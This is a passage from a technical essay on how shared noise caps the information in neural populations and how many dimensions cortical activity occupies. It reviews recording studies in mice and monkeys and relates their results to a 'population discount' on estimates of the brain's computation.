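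The effect of shared noise follows from the general formula for linear Fisher information, f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′, where f′ is the list of all the neurons' tuning-curve slopes and Σ is the matrix of their noise variances and covariances. If the encoded quantity jitters from trial to trial with variance ε, the jitter adds ε f′f′ᵀ to Σ, which increases the covariance of any two neurons by ε times the product of their slopes.

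Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, show what this does to a linear readout. An unbiased readout has to change its estimate by one degree when the edge turns by one degree. It therefore passes on all of the jitter too, which adds ε to its error variance whatever its weights. If the information without the jitter is I₀, the smallest error variance is 1/I₀ + ε, and the information is the inverse of this:

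I = I₀/(1 + εI₀)

As the population grows, I₀ may increase without limit, but I cannot exceed 1/ε.

Suppose each neuron has a Fisher information of 0.1 per square degree, as in the earlier example. Without jitter, 100 such neurons could estimate orientation with a standard deviation of 0.32 degrees, and 10,000 could do so with 0.03 degrees. With a jitter of 1 degree, the standard deviations are 1.05 and 1.00 degrees, so the extra 9,900 neurons barely improve the estimate. A jitter of only 0.1 degrees still halves the information in 1,000 neurons, but it produces a correlation of just 0.001 between any two of them, which would be very hard to detect among other shared noise.

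The ceiling of 1/c applies to the special case in which all the neurons respond identically, so noise that raises or lowers all their counts together has the same effect on the counts as a change in the quantity. Moosavi and colleagues prove more generally that if the information in ever larger random samples from a fixed population rises towards a ceiling, the noise must contain a term of the form ε f′f′ᵀ, where ε is the inverse of the ceiling. An earlier proof covered only particular kinds of noise.

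This ceiling applies to distinctions between nearby values. Mahuas and colleagues found that in a model with two neurons, strengthening this kind of noise always reduced the Fisher information but could increase the total information about a widely varying stimulus. Researchers also disagree about whether real populations have such a ceiling. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports signs of one, while Moosavi and colleagues find that information in the mouse visual cortex grows more slowly than the number of neurons but without limit.

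Animals' choices provide some indirect evidence that shared noise limits averaging. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues show that if the brain reads a population optimally, the correlation between a neuron's activity and the animal's estimate equals the animal's threshold (the smallest difference it can reliably detect) divided by the threshold for a readout of that neuron alone. With 10,000 equally informative and independent neurons, each would have a correlation of only 0.01. But in monkeys judging which way they were moving, neurons in two cortical areas had correlations large enough to measure easily.

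One explanation is that the information in these areas is limited, however many neurons they contain. Another is that the information keeps growing with the number of neurons, but the brain relies on the noisiest patterns of activity and fails to use most of it. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues find that the data rule out unlimited information combined with optimal readout. Under either explanation, the estimate that guides behaviour is much less precise than averaging independent neurons would allow.

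### Where the ceiling comes from

The retina and inner ear extract a finite amount of information about a stimulus. Averbeck and colleagues point out that no later stage can have more than this, so information must level off as more neurons are added. They consider it an open question how many neurons this takes and whether the information levels off well below the limit set by the input. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* applies the same reasoning within the brain. When a small population provides the input to a much larger one, the larger one processes the input's noise along with its signal, and its code becomes highly redundant.

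Neurons also share noise because they share inputs. Shadlen and Newsome argue that a brain made of noisy neurons cannot avoid this sharing. If every neuron needed 100 inputs that it shared with no other neuron, a single neuron's signal would require a million neurons three stages back.

However, shared wiring may not explain all of the measured correlation. In Shadlen and Newsome's model, the correlation between two neurons is roughly 0.36 times the fraction of excitatory inputs they share plus 0.22 times the fraction of inhibitory inputs they share. Two neurons would have to share about a quarter of each type of input to reach a typical measured correlation of 0.15. But according to anatomical estimates, the chance that two nearby neurons receive an excitatory synapse from the same axon is only about 9%. Shadlen and Newsome suspect that much of the remaining correlation is noise from earlier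 stages. Small eye movements could also contribute, since they affect all the neurons that respond to the same part of an image.

Connections within an area and feedback from other areas also affect the noise. Averbeck and colleagues describe simulations of two kinds of circuit in the visual cortex. In one, the inputs alone determined how sharply neurons were tuned to orientation. In the other, the inputs gave neurons weaker tuning, which connections between cortical neurons then sharpened. Although the tuning curves matched, the circuits with sharpening always contained less information, because their neurons shared noise differently.

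Noise from another brain area might limit only the precision of the population that receives it. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues note that a circuit reading both areas could in principle subtract this noise. The brain as a whole may therefore be able to represent the quantity more precisely than that population's limit suggests.

### What a ceiling means for the discount

Shared noise does not change the number of synaptic events, so it does not change the population discount for groups of a given size. It does change how precise those groups are, and so how many spikes it takes to reach a given relative error e. For M target neurons, each connected to a given source neuron with probability p, the earlier formula becomes

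population discount = (Mp/e²) × (N/effective number)

If averaging 1,000 source neurons with shared noise is only as precise as averaging 91 independent ones, their effective number is 91, and the discount is 11 times what the formula for independent neurons would give for the same precision. Correlations that improve precision reduce the discount, because they raise the effective number above the actual number of neurons, so fewer spikes are enough.

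The following example uses 100 target neurons, which again jointly represent one variable, and a connection probability of 0.1. The source neurons respond in the same way, fire one spike per second, and have a correlation of 0.01 over a 0.1-second window.

| Source neurons | Error if independent | Error with c = 0.01 | Population discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 45% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 1,000 |
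| 10,000 | 3% | 32% | 10,000 |

The mechanistic estimate rises tenfold from the second row to the third, while the error hardly changes. The computer still needs only one operation, and its variable need not be more precise, so in this respect a ceiling supports a large discount.

If a population of neurons can estimate orientation with a standard deviation of 1 degree at best, a computer needs only 8 bits to represent the estimate. Eight bits would divide 180 degrees into steps of 0.7 degrees, and rounding to the nearest step would add only about 4% to the error variance. Even if a circuit that read several areas together could reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 degrees, the computer would need only three or four more bits.

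The same ceiling undermines the usual explanation for why the brain uses so many neurons to represent one variable. Meister suggested that it does so because a single neuron cannot represent the variable robustly. In the example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 source neurons reduces the error by only about one percentage point, which hardly seems to justify the extra energy and space. If Shadlen and Newsome are right that the gains level off at 50 to 100 neurons, averaging can explain groups of that size but not groups of thousands.

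Neurons beyond the number at which averaging stops improving accuracy must be either surplus or doing something else. If they are surplus, a program can leave them out, and the estimate can be lowered by all of their computation. Some could be useful to the brain but unnecessary in a program. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues point out that when a code is highly redundant, many different sets of weights extract almost all of its information, so a circuit can perform well without finding the best ones. A program that stores the variable directly doesn't have to find weights, so it wouldn't need extra neurons for this purpose.

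But if the extra neurons also carry information about other quantities or help to compute something, a program has to do that work too, and the estimate could fall by a factor far smaller than 10,000. A limit on the information about orientation does not rule this out, since the same neurons could still add information about contrast or movement.

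## What large recordings show about where information levels off

In theory, a population's information about a quantity could level off after a hundred neurons, after a hundred thousand, or never. Until recently, nobody could record enough neurons at once to find out. Several groups have now made such recordings, mostly in mice looking at striped patterns. Most report a ceiling, but their estimates of the number of neurons needed to get close to it range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. One group saw no levelling off in recordings of about 20,000 neurons.

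### How to measure information in a recording

Most of these experiments use calcium imaging. The neurons contain a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell after a spike, and a microscope films many neurons at once. The researchers show the animal a few stimuli hundreds of times each and calculate how well a linear readout could use the neurons' activity on a single trial to tell two of the stimuli apart. The usual measure is d′, the distance between the average readouts for the two stimuli divided by the readout's standard deviation. The square of d′ behaves like linear Fisher information, so it adds up across independent neurons.

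Researchers measure how shared noise affects information by shuffling trials. The data might form a table with a row for each of 200 presentations of the same pattern and a column for each neuron. Shuffling reorders each column separately. Each neuron keeps the same responses, so its mean and variance don't change, but each row now combines responses from different presentations, which removes the noise correlations between neurons. If the shuffled data contain more information than the real data, the correlations reduced the information, and the difference is the redundancy.

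The number of trials also affects the result. A readout fitted and tested on the same trials looks too good, because it exploits accidental patterns in the noise. With normally distributed noise, N neurons and T trials of each stimulus, the estimate of d′² will on average be

expected estimate = (true d′² + 2N/T) × (2T − 2)/(2T − N − 3)

The term 2N/T arises because errors in the measured averages make the two stimuli seem further apart than they are. The multiplier comes from errors in the measured covariances, which make some patterns of activity seem less noisy than they are. With 300 neurons, 300 trials per stimulus and a true d′² of 10, the estimate would average about 24. Bias correction inverts the formula to recover the 10.

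The correction fails when there are more neurons than trials. Researchers then have to compress the activity into a few dimensions or test the readout on trials they did not use to fit it. Testing on fresh trials tends to underestimate the information, because a readout fitted on too few trials performs worse than the best possible one. This shortfall grows with the number of neurons, so it can make information appear to level off.

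### A ceiling in the mouse visual cortex

For *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding* (2020), Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues built a microscope with 16 laser beams to film neurons across the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. They recorded 1,031 to 2,191 neurons in each of five awake mice while the mice watched drifting gratings (moving parallel stripes) tilted 30 degrees left or right of vertical. After excluding trials on which the mouse ran, they had 217 to 332 trials per stimulus. This was far fewer than the number of neurons, so they first reduced the activity to the five dimensions that best separated the two gratings.

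In the shuffled data, d′² rose in a straight line as Rumyantsev and colleagues added neurons, but in the real data it flattened beyond about 1,000. The real curve fitted the saturation formula for information-limiting correlations, in which n neurons carry a fraction n/(n + h) of the ceiling and h is the number of neurons that carry half of it. The fit puts h at about 530. By this formula, 1,000 neurons carry 65% of the ceiling, so about a third of the information was still to be gained when the flattening began. Two thousand neurons would carry 79%, and reaching 95% would take about 10,000.

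The average noise correlation between two neurons was 0.06. If every pair had had that correlation and all the neurons had responded alike, the effective number of neurons could not have exceeded 17. Information kept growing far beyond that point because the largest pattern of shared noise was nearly unrelated to the difference between the gratings. About 90% of the noise fluctuations were in patterns that did not limit information, and the patterns that did were about ten times weaker. A readout that ignored noise correlations did almost as well as the best one.

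These recordings also help explain why earlier studies of neuron pairs disagreed. A few hundred trials are too few to measure the correlation of an individual pair well. Shuffling the data should remove noise correlations, yet the correlations measured after shuffling still had about half the variance of those in the real data, all of it due to chance.

*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* describes smaller recordings, of 273 to 386 V1 neurons in four mice. The mice watched faint gratings drifting in eight directions, and the researchers repeated each direction at least as many times as they had neurons so that they could correct the bias. Under the saturation formula, plotting the inverse of the information against the inverse of the number of neurons gives a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the inverse of the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the line would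 pass through zero, but it met the axis above zero in every session. Extrapolation suggested that capturing 95% of the information about direction would take tens of thousands of the hundreds of thousands of neurons in mouse V1.

Raising the contrast of the gratings from 10% to 25% increased the information in the recorded neurons. It also seemed to raise the ceiling in three of the four sessions where the recorded information had clearly increased. The number of neurons needed to get close to the ceiling hardly changed. Where the ceiling tripled, a population large enough to reach 95% of the lower ceiling would still reach 93% of the higher one.

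The same recordings are a reason to be cautious about calling neurons spare. A well-chosen 30% of the recorded neurons carried 90% of the recorded information for telling one pair of directions apart, but only about 55% for a neighbouring pair. A program that kept only those neurons would therefore lose nearly half the information for the second comparison. The researchers looked for a subset that was good for all directions, but none did reliably better than neurons picked at random.

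### Why extrapolation is risky

Suppose it takes 20,000 neurons to reach 95% of the information ceiling. Reaching half the ceiling would then take about 1,050 neurons. The smaller recordings average 329 neurons, which would carry only 24% of the ceiling, so the researchers must infer the rest of the curve from roughly its first quarter.

Very different curves can look alike over such a short stretch. For example, one population might reach half its maximum information at 1,000 neurons, while another's information grows without limit as the number of neurons raised to the power 0.85. If the two have equal information at 100 neurons, they stay within 2% of each other up to 300, but at 100,000 the second has about 30 times as much. This is one way in which *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* could find signs of a ceiling in mouse V1 while Moosavi and colleagues find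 slow growth without limit.

Rumyantsev and colleagues estimate that detecting saturation directly requires recording roughly 800 to 1,500 neurons. They think this is probably why it did not show up in earlier recordings of fewer than 350 neurons.

Calcium imaging adds further uncertainty because fluorescence reflects spikes imperfectly. The resulting errors are mostly independent across neurons, so they should average out rather than create a false ceiling. But they make each neuron look less informative than it is, so estimates of how many V1 neurons are needed to approach the ceiling may be somewhat too high.

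### Prefrontal cortex and hippocampus

Bartolo and colleagues (2020) looked for a ceiling on information in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and choice. They recorded up to 800 neurons at once with implanted electrodes in two monkeys that chose whether to look left or right. Information about the chosen direction grew more slowly than the number of neurons. With all the neurons, d′ was about 7, high enough that a readout would confuse left and right only about once in 4,000 trials.

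The estimated limit on information depends on the method. Comparing the errors of two halves of the recorded population gives a limiting d′ of 10 to 14, while extrapolating the curve gives a considerably higher value. Even by the lower estimates, the recorded neurons carried only about a quarter to a half of the available information. The monkey has no obvious use for the rest, at least for this choice, because 800 neurons already carry enough information to make errors extremely rare.

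Information about location levels off much sooner in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. Hazon, Minces and colleagues (2022), in *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity limit the accuracy*, imaged 151 to 497 neurons in its CA1 area in each of 110 sessions, as 12 mice ran back and forth along a 120-centimetre track. A linear readout estimated the mouse's position with a typical error of 9.4 centimetres. After shuffling, the error fell to 5.2 centimetres, which corresponds to about 3.3 times as much information. The 235 neurons in a typical session, with their shared noise, therefore located the mouse about as well as 70 independent neurons would have.

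Hazon and colleagues extrapolated that the error in decoding a mouse's position would not fall below about 10 centimetres, roughly the length of a mouse, however many neurons the readout used. They estimated that adding neurons brings negligible gains beyond 346 to 1,402 neurons, depending on the animal. The upper part of mouse CA1 contains an estimated 166,000 to 448,000 such neurons. Information levelled off at a larger number of neurons in mice whose neurons had more varied response profiles along the track, which fits the theoretical argument that irregular tuning makes shared noise easier to cancel.

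A computer could store a position this coarse in four bits, enough to divide the track into 16 steps of 7.5 centimetres. Rounding to the nearest step would add only about 5% to the error variance. But a mouse on a narrow track has to represent its position in only one dimension. In an open room it would need at least two, and the hippocampus also has to distinguish one room from another.

### Orientation coding far finer than behaviour

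Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded many more neurons and found much more precise coding. A typical recording covered about 20,000 V1 neurons, and the largest covered 50,000. In the most demanding test, mice saw about 4,000 gratings with orientations between 43 and 47 degrees, and a linear readout judged whether each was above or below 45. The threshold, meaning the difference at which the readout was right 75% of the time, was 0.35 degrees for V1 neurons and 0.37 degrees for neurons from higher visual areas.

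Stringer and colleagues estimated that this threshold is almost 100 times finer than the thresholds mice reach in behavioural experiments. Since information varies as the inverse square of the threshold, the mice would be using about one ten-thousandth of the orientation information in their visual cortex. The threshold was still falling as the researchers added neurons and trials, and they extrapolated that it would level off near 0.1 degrees.

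They tested several possible explanations for the gap. Making the gratings smaller, fainter or noisier, or showing them for as little as a tenth of a second, raised the threshold only modestly. Difficulty learning the task did not seem to explain the gap either. A simulated neuron that adjusted its input weights after each trial, using only whether its answer was right, reached 81% correct on a difficult version of the task, compared with 85% for the best linear readout.

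The information in these recordings may still have a ceiling, but a very high one. One can test for it by splitting the neurons into two halves and estimating the orientation from each. Noise confined to one half affects only that half's estimate, while noise that no readout can remove shifts both estimates in the same direction, so the covariance of the two errors measures the information-limiting noise. In these recordings, the standard deviation of that noise is about 0.8 degrees when the gratings cover all orientations and about 0.26 degrees when they cover only the narrow range. Standard methods give about 4 degrees when applied to subsets of these recordings that match the size of the earlier recordings. Much of the disagreement about the ceiling may therefore come from differences in the number of neurons recorded.

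Marius Pachitariu, one of the researchers, gives a similar explanation in *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*, a news article from Janelia, where he works. He says that more neurons and more stimuli make finer differences measurable. But Rumyantsev and colleagues reanalysed an earlier public release of the group's data and found that d′ levelled off there too.

Pachitariu also considers it a mystery why the brain would spend so much energy on noise. He allows that each neuron might fire more reliably if researchers found the right stimulus for it. In that case, some of the apparent noise in these studies would be unrecognised signal.

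### Limited information or poor readout

Britten and colleagues (1992) compared neurons with behaviour long before such large recordings were possible. They had monkeys judge which way a cloud of flickering dots was moving. Many single neurons in a motion-sensitive part of the visual cortex signalled the direction about as reliably as the monkey did. Zohary and colleagues' measurements helped to explain this puzzling match.

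Shadlen and colleagues (1996) built the explanation into a pooling model, in which the monkey compares the average activity of two groups of neurons, one for each direction. Because the neurons share noise, enlarging the groups beyond about 100 neurons hardly improves the decision. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) simulated how a group's average activity changes over time. They found that it keeps much of a single neuron's variability, which limits how faithfully the group can transmit a rapidly changing signal.

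Single neurons do not always perform as well as the animal, though. Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found that mice need less than a tenth of a second to reach their best performance at telling orientations apart. In that time, a barely visible grating evokes so few spikes in V1 that single neurons do not reliably signal its orientation. Accuracy improves quickly as neurons are combined. So for brief, faint stimuli, the mouse needs a group of neurons, as the simple averaging argument assumes.

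Two readings of such comparisons came up earlier: either the information itself is limited, or later stages of the brain read it poorly.

Some evidence suggests that information is limited. Rumyantsev and colleagues repeated their experiment with gratings tilted only 6 degrees either way. They extrapolated that the smallest tilt mice could distinguish would be 2.4 degrees either way. Behavioural measurements of the finest pattern mice can see imply 2.3 degrees, though the researchers say the close agreement is probably a coincidence. Smith and Parker (2021) recorded neurons in monkeys judging visual depth (*Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*). Potentially harmful noise correlations fluctuated over time, and fluctuations just before the monkey detected the stimulus accompanied changes in its accuracy.

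Stringer and colleagues' thresholds favour poor readout as the explanation for behavioural errors. They also report that variability in the visual cortex did not contribute to variability in behaviour during a task, which would be surprising if cortical noise caused the errors. But the size of the gap between neural and behavioural thresholds depends on which behavioural experiment one trusts. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* lists published thresholds for mice ranging from 6.6 degrees to 30–40 degrees. A mouse in such an experiment may be distracted, poorly trained or guessing, so its threshold may be a poor measure of what its brain could do with the same signals.

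Pitkow and colleagues (2015) proposed testing readout by measuring the correlation between neurons and choices. This correlation rules out optimal use of unlimited information, but the information could still be limited or the brain could be using it suboptimally. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues also drew on experiments in which researchers had silenced one of two brain areas in monkeys judging which way they were moving. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area predicted the monkeys' choices better than those in the dorsal medial superior temporal area, yet only silencing the latter impaired the monkeys' judgments. Depending on the assumed noise, the brain was giving the ventral intraparietal area either too much weight or too little.

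The choice between the readings matters less for the population discount than for what the extra neurons contribute. A computer can hold even the finest of these estimates in a single variable, and if readout is poor, a program that only has to match the animal's behaviour in the task could use a coarser value. If information is limited, most of the extra neurons add almost no information about orientation; otherwise, they add precision that the mouse does not use in the laboratory but might need elsewhere.

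### Redundancy that grows with learning

The same neurons can be more or less redundant depending on what the animal has learned and what it is doing. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, followed two monkeys for weeks as they learned to tell orientations apart in noisy films. Each monkey learned two tasks, horizontal against vertical and one diagonal against the other. Electrodes in V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing, picked up 34 units per session on average in one monkey and 83 in the other. (A unit is a single neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate.)

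At the start of training, shuffling the trials made almost no difference to the information. By the end, about half of the information in each neuron overlapped with that in others. This contradicts the common view that learning should reduce overlap because it wastes neurons. Each neuron carried more information than before, and the total in the recorded group also rose in three of the four tasks, though more slowly, so the overlap did not result from the population losing information. Average noise correlations showed no consistent change, so a study that measured only those would have missed the increase in overlap.

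Liu and colleagues propose that the neurons learn to share evidence. In these films, the orientation in one place predicts it everywhere else, and the orientation at one moment predicts what follows. Later brain areas can combine this evidence and send the result back, so that every neuron's activity reflects evidence from the others. In a simulated population of 256 neurons, learning slightly reduced the total information but increased the amount in any small subset. This would help a circuit that receives input from only some of the neurons.

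It would also explain the puzzle that Britten and colleagues raised, that a single neuron can perform about as well as the whole animal. After training, a neuron would already carry information gathered by many others, and the monkeys in Britten's experiments were highly trained. Liu and colleagues note that the results also fit other explanations, for instance that redundancy makes a population easier to read or speeds up learning.

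An overlap of one half means that the 55 units carried about as much information as 27 or 28 independent ones. If the saturation formula applied to these units, the 55 would carry half of the maximum information, and about 1,000 would carry 95%. Liu and colleagues do not make this extrapolation, which assumes that unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones.

This kind of redundancy does not translate directly into a discount on the population's computation. A program could store the shared estimate once, but it would still have to combine the evidence from different places and moments, and some of the synaptic events counted in the mechanistic estimate do that combining. In three of the four cases, the same neurons were also less redundant when the monkeys merely watched similar films on the same days than when they performed the task. A program that permanently merged these neurons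 into one variable would therefore reproduce what they do during the task, but might not reproduce what they do the rest of the time.

### Telling 32 gratings or 32 pictures apart

Information can also level off because it has reached the maximum that the set of stimuli allows. The analysis by Li and colleagues described earlier, which treated neurons as independent and as either active or silent, has a ceiling of 5 bits because it used 32 stimuli, and identifying one of 32 stimuli takes at most 5 bits. That ceiling cannot reveal any limit due to shared noise.

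Information about natural images came within 1% of its maximum with 513 neurons, slightly fewer than the 613 needed for gratings, although one might expect images that differ in so many ways to need many more. Each added neuron reduced the remaining uncertainty by about 1.2% for natural images and 1.0% for gratings. This is probably because 32 arbitrary natural images differ so much that almost any sizeable group of neurons responds differently to each.

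Neurons that seemed unresponsive also contributed information. Li and colleagues classed only 2,651 of the 8,991 neurons in the grating experiment as responding significantly to at least seven of the stimuli. The responsive neurons reduced the uncertainty by 1.6% per neuron, and the others reduced it by 0.7%. With photographs, the figures were 2.4% and 0.8%. Counting only the clearly responsive neurons as useful would therefore overestimate how many are spare.

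The true number for photographs may be higher than 513, because independence is a less realistic assumption for them. Identifying a photograph from a known set of 32 is also much easier than representing what is in it, since identification takes only 5 bits, too few to specify where the photograph's edges are.

### How many neurons reach most of the ceiling

The table below lists the estimates. Each applies only to the quantity tested, under the conditions of that experiment. The neurons may also carry information about other quantities, so none of the figures is a population discount, and dividing the number of neurons in an area by the number in the last column does not give one.

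| Study | Animal and area | Quantity tested | Neurons recorded at once | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumyantsev and colleagues | Mouse V1 | Which of two tilts | 1,031–2,191 | About 10,000 for 95%, calculated from their fit |
| *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* | Mouse V1 | Direction of drift | 273–386 | Tens of thousands for 95% |
| Bartolo and colleagues | Monkey prefrontal cortex | Left or right eye movement | Up to 800 | More than were recorded |
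| Hazon and colleagues | Mouse hippocampus | Position on a track | 151–497 | 346–1,402 before gains become negligible |
| Stringer and colleagues | Mouse V1 | Orientation near 45 degrees | About 20,000 | No levelling off seen |
| Liu and colleagues | Monkey V4 | Which of two orientations | 34 or 83 units on average | Not estimated |
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1 | Which of 32 gratings | 8,991 | 613 for 99%, if neurons are independent |
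| Li and colleagues | Mouse visual cortex | Which of 32 photographs | 11,523 | 513 for 99%, if neurons are independent |

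## How many quantities one population carries at once

Most of the experiments so far tested one quantity at a time, such as the orientation of a grating. If the same neurons also carry other quantities, the population discount depends on the number of neurons per quantity, so even a large population may permit only a small discount.

### Ten thousand neurons with one variable or a thousand

Suppose 10,000 source neurons drive 10,000 target neurons. As in the earlier examples, each source neuron fires once per second and connects to any given target neuron with probability 0.1, and the window lasts a tenth of a second. The source neurons then fire 1,000 spikes per window, and each spike reaches 1,000 target neurons. At one FLOP per synaptic event, the mechanistic estimate is a million FLOPs per window.

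If each population carries one variable, the computer needs a single multiply-add, so the discount is a million. If each population carries 1,000 variables, the discount depends on how the variables are connected. When every target variable depends on one source variable, the computer needs 1,000 multiply-adds, and the discount is 1,000. When every target variable depends on all the source variables, it needs a million multiply-adds, as many as there were synaptic events, so the discount is 1 even though 1,000 numbers have replaced 10,000 neurons.

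When every target variable depends on every source variable and the two populations are the same size, the formula is short. With n neurons per variable, connection probability p, firing rate r and window T,

population discount = n²prT

A population of 100 neurons that carries ten variables has the same discount as a population of 10,000 neurons that carries 1,000, because both have ten neurons per variable. With n neurons per variable, the discount on firing decisions is a factor of n, because one variable replaces n neurons.

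Noise limits how many variables a population can usefully carry. If a population fires 1,000 spikes in a window and uses them all to encode one variable, the relative error is 3%. If 1,000 variables share those spikes equally, each gets the equivalent of one spike and has an error of 100%. With independent neurons, the population could carry only ten variables in this window while keeping every error to 10%. It could carry more if larger errors were acceptable, or if the variables changed slowly enough to allow a longer window.

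### How researchers count dimensions

Researchers measure the dimensionality of a population's activity, the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, because they cannot read the number of variables directly off a recording. The activity at any moment can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron. If 1,000 neurons varied independently, the points would spread in 1,000 directions, but if they all followed one signal in fixed proportions, the points would lie on a line. When the points stay close to a flat or curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, neuroscientists call the surface a neural manifold.

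Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. Each direction, or component, is a pattern of activity across the neurons. Researchers can count the components needed to reach some share of the variance, such as 80%, but the share is arbitrary. The participation ratio avoids that choice. If λᵢ is the variance along the ith component,

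participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

Recanatesi, Ocker and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dimensionality in recurrent spiking networks* that the participation ratio equals M if M components share all the variance equally. In many settings, it roughly matches the number of components needed to explain 80% of the variance.

The participation ratio can be far lower than the number of components needed to capture most of the variance, because it gives little weight to weak components. Suppose one component has a variance of 50 and fifty others have a variance of 1 each. The participation ratio is 3.9, but it takes 31 components to reach 80% of the variance. If the weak components matter to the brain, a program with four variables would leave out most of them.

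### Evidence for a few dimensions

Carlsmith's figure of about ten variables for a local network of thousands of neurons implies hundreds of neurons per variable. For the ten-variable figure he cites *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* (Wärnberg and Kumar, 2019), a simulation study that did not measure it and that relies on other groups' recordings for the claim that real activity is low-dimensional. Its networks had 1,000 neurons and were wired to hold two variables, and two components explained most of the variance in their firing.

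Wärnberg and Kumar set out to explain an experiment in which Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys control a computer through the recorded activity of their neurons. The monkeys learned quickly when the task needed only new combinations of the population's usual patterns, and slowly or not at all when it needed other patterns. In Wärnberg and Kumar's simulations, rearranging the variables within the existing patterns barely changed the synaptic weights, whereas moving them to new patterns required rewiring the network. The experiment is some evidence that the patterns reflect how the circuit is built.

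Some recordings do show ten or fewer dimensions. *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus* found roughly three dimensions for dozens of hippocampal neurons in rats running a maze, and about five in the subiculum, a neighbouring region. In primate visual cortex, *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* found that tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant patterns of shared variability. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) describes recordings from the motor system of the sea slug *Aplysia* in which five to eight components accounted for 80% of the variance during an escape gallop. Adding more components did not improve predictions of the motor output.

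Humphries distinguishes a weak and a strong principle for interpreting such results. Under the weak principle, a few dimensions are a convenient summary of complicated data. Under the strong principle, the circuit operates with a few variables and uses many neurons because neurons and synapses are unreliable. A large population discount requires the strong principle, since a summary that captures most of the variance may still leave out activity that affects behaviour.

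### Evidence for many dimensions

Stringer and colleagues found far more dimensions when they showed mice natural images. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reports that the variance of the nth component fell as 1/n, so the hundredth component had a hundredth of the variance of the first. If this law held across 10,000 components, the first 3,800 or so would account for 90% of the variance, though the participation ratio would be only 58.

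Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons while mice viewed 2,800 images, each shown twice. Random noise differs between the two presentations, so they could estimate how much of each component's variance repeated. The long tail of weak components is therefore unlikely to be simply noise.

However, the tail may be shorter than they thought. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) reanalysed the data and found a bias in the original method. That method derives the components from noisy responses, and the noise can turn the components away from the directions in which the true responses vary most. In simulations matched to the recordings, this made the variance seem to fall more slowly than it did. With a method designed to avoid the bias, the variance fell slowly at first and then about 20% more steeply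 than 1/n. About ten components held some 30% of the variance.

If the variance fell more steeply, as 1/n^1.2 throughout, reaching 90% of it would take about 900 of the 10,000 components instead of 3,800. This is a rough illustration, not Pospisil and Pillow's own estimate, and their curve is flatter at the start. But it suggests that a correction of this size could remove most of the dimensions and still leave hundreds. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), adds that models of the visual cortex predict the main components at least 25% better than they predict single neurons, which is encouraging for attempts to replace the neurons with something simpler.

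*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found a similar gradual decline in people, across almost four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. The study used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen and pools the activity of many neurons at each point, so it can't show how many neurons carry each dimension. The pattern held for images that the researchers had kept out of the fitting, and different people shared many of the dimensions, so the weak ones are hard to attribute to noise.

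Manley, Demas and colleagues imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex (*Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, 2024). Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour accounted for half of the variance, but the total number of dimensions kept growing as the researchers added neurons, without levelling off. They interpret the additional dimensions as internal variables with no immediate link to behaviour. If so, a program that kept only the sixteen would lose many signals. However, some of the additional dimensions may have no effect on anything the mouse does, and a recording alone cannot rule this out.

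### Why the counts disagree

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, conclude that dimensionality does level off. They analysed recordings of 125 to 520 neurons in the visual cortex of mice facing a grey screen, and wrote the participation ratio of N neurons as

participation ratio = N/(1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

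Here m is the average covariance between two neurons, s is the standard deviation of the covariances, and v is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, each divided by the average variance. As N grows, the ratio approaches 1/(m² + s²). They extrapolate that it levels off by a few thousand neurons. They checked the method on larger recordings from the frontal cortex, where an extrapolation from 275 neurons agreed well with measurements from up to 10,000 neurons.

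The resulting dimensionality is small compared with the number of neurons, but Dahmen and colleagues stress that it is still at least in the hundreds. In their theory, the dimensionality, measured by the participation ratio, equals the number of neurons times (1 − R²)². R measures how strongly neurons in the network drive one another, and activity becomes unstable when R reaches 1. The researchers estimate that R was above 0.8 in 93% of the activity states they identified and above 0.9 in 17%. In a network of 10,000 neurons, an R of 0.8 would give about 1,300 dimensions, or 8 neurons per dimension, and an R of 0.9 would give about 360, or 28 neurons for each.

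This result need not contradict Manley and colleagues, who count statistically significant patterns without weighting them by variance. Suppose the nth pattern's variance is proportional to 1/n and each added neuron adds another weak pattern. Going from 10,000 neurons to a million would then multiply the number of patterns by 100 but raise the participation ratio only from 58 to 126. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* also derives a bound on dimensionality, and points to differences in method when comparing its results with those of Manley and colleagues.

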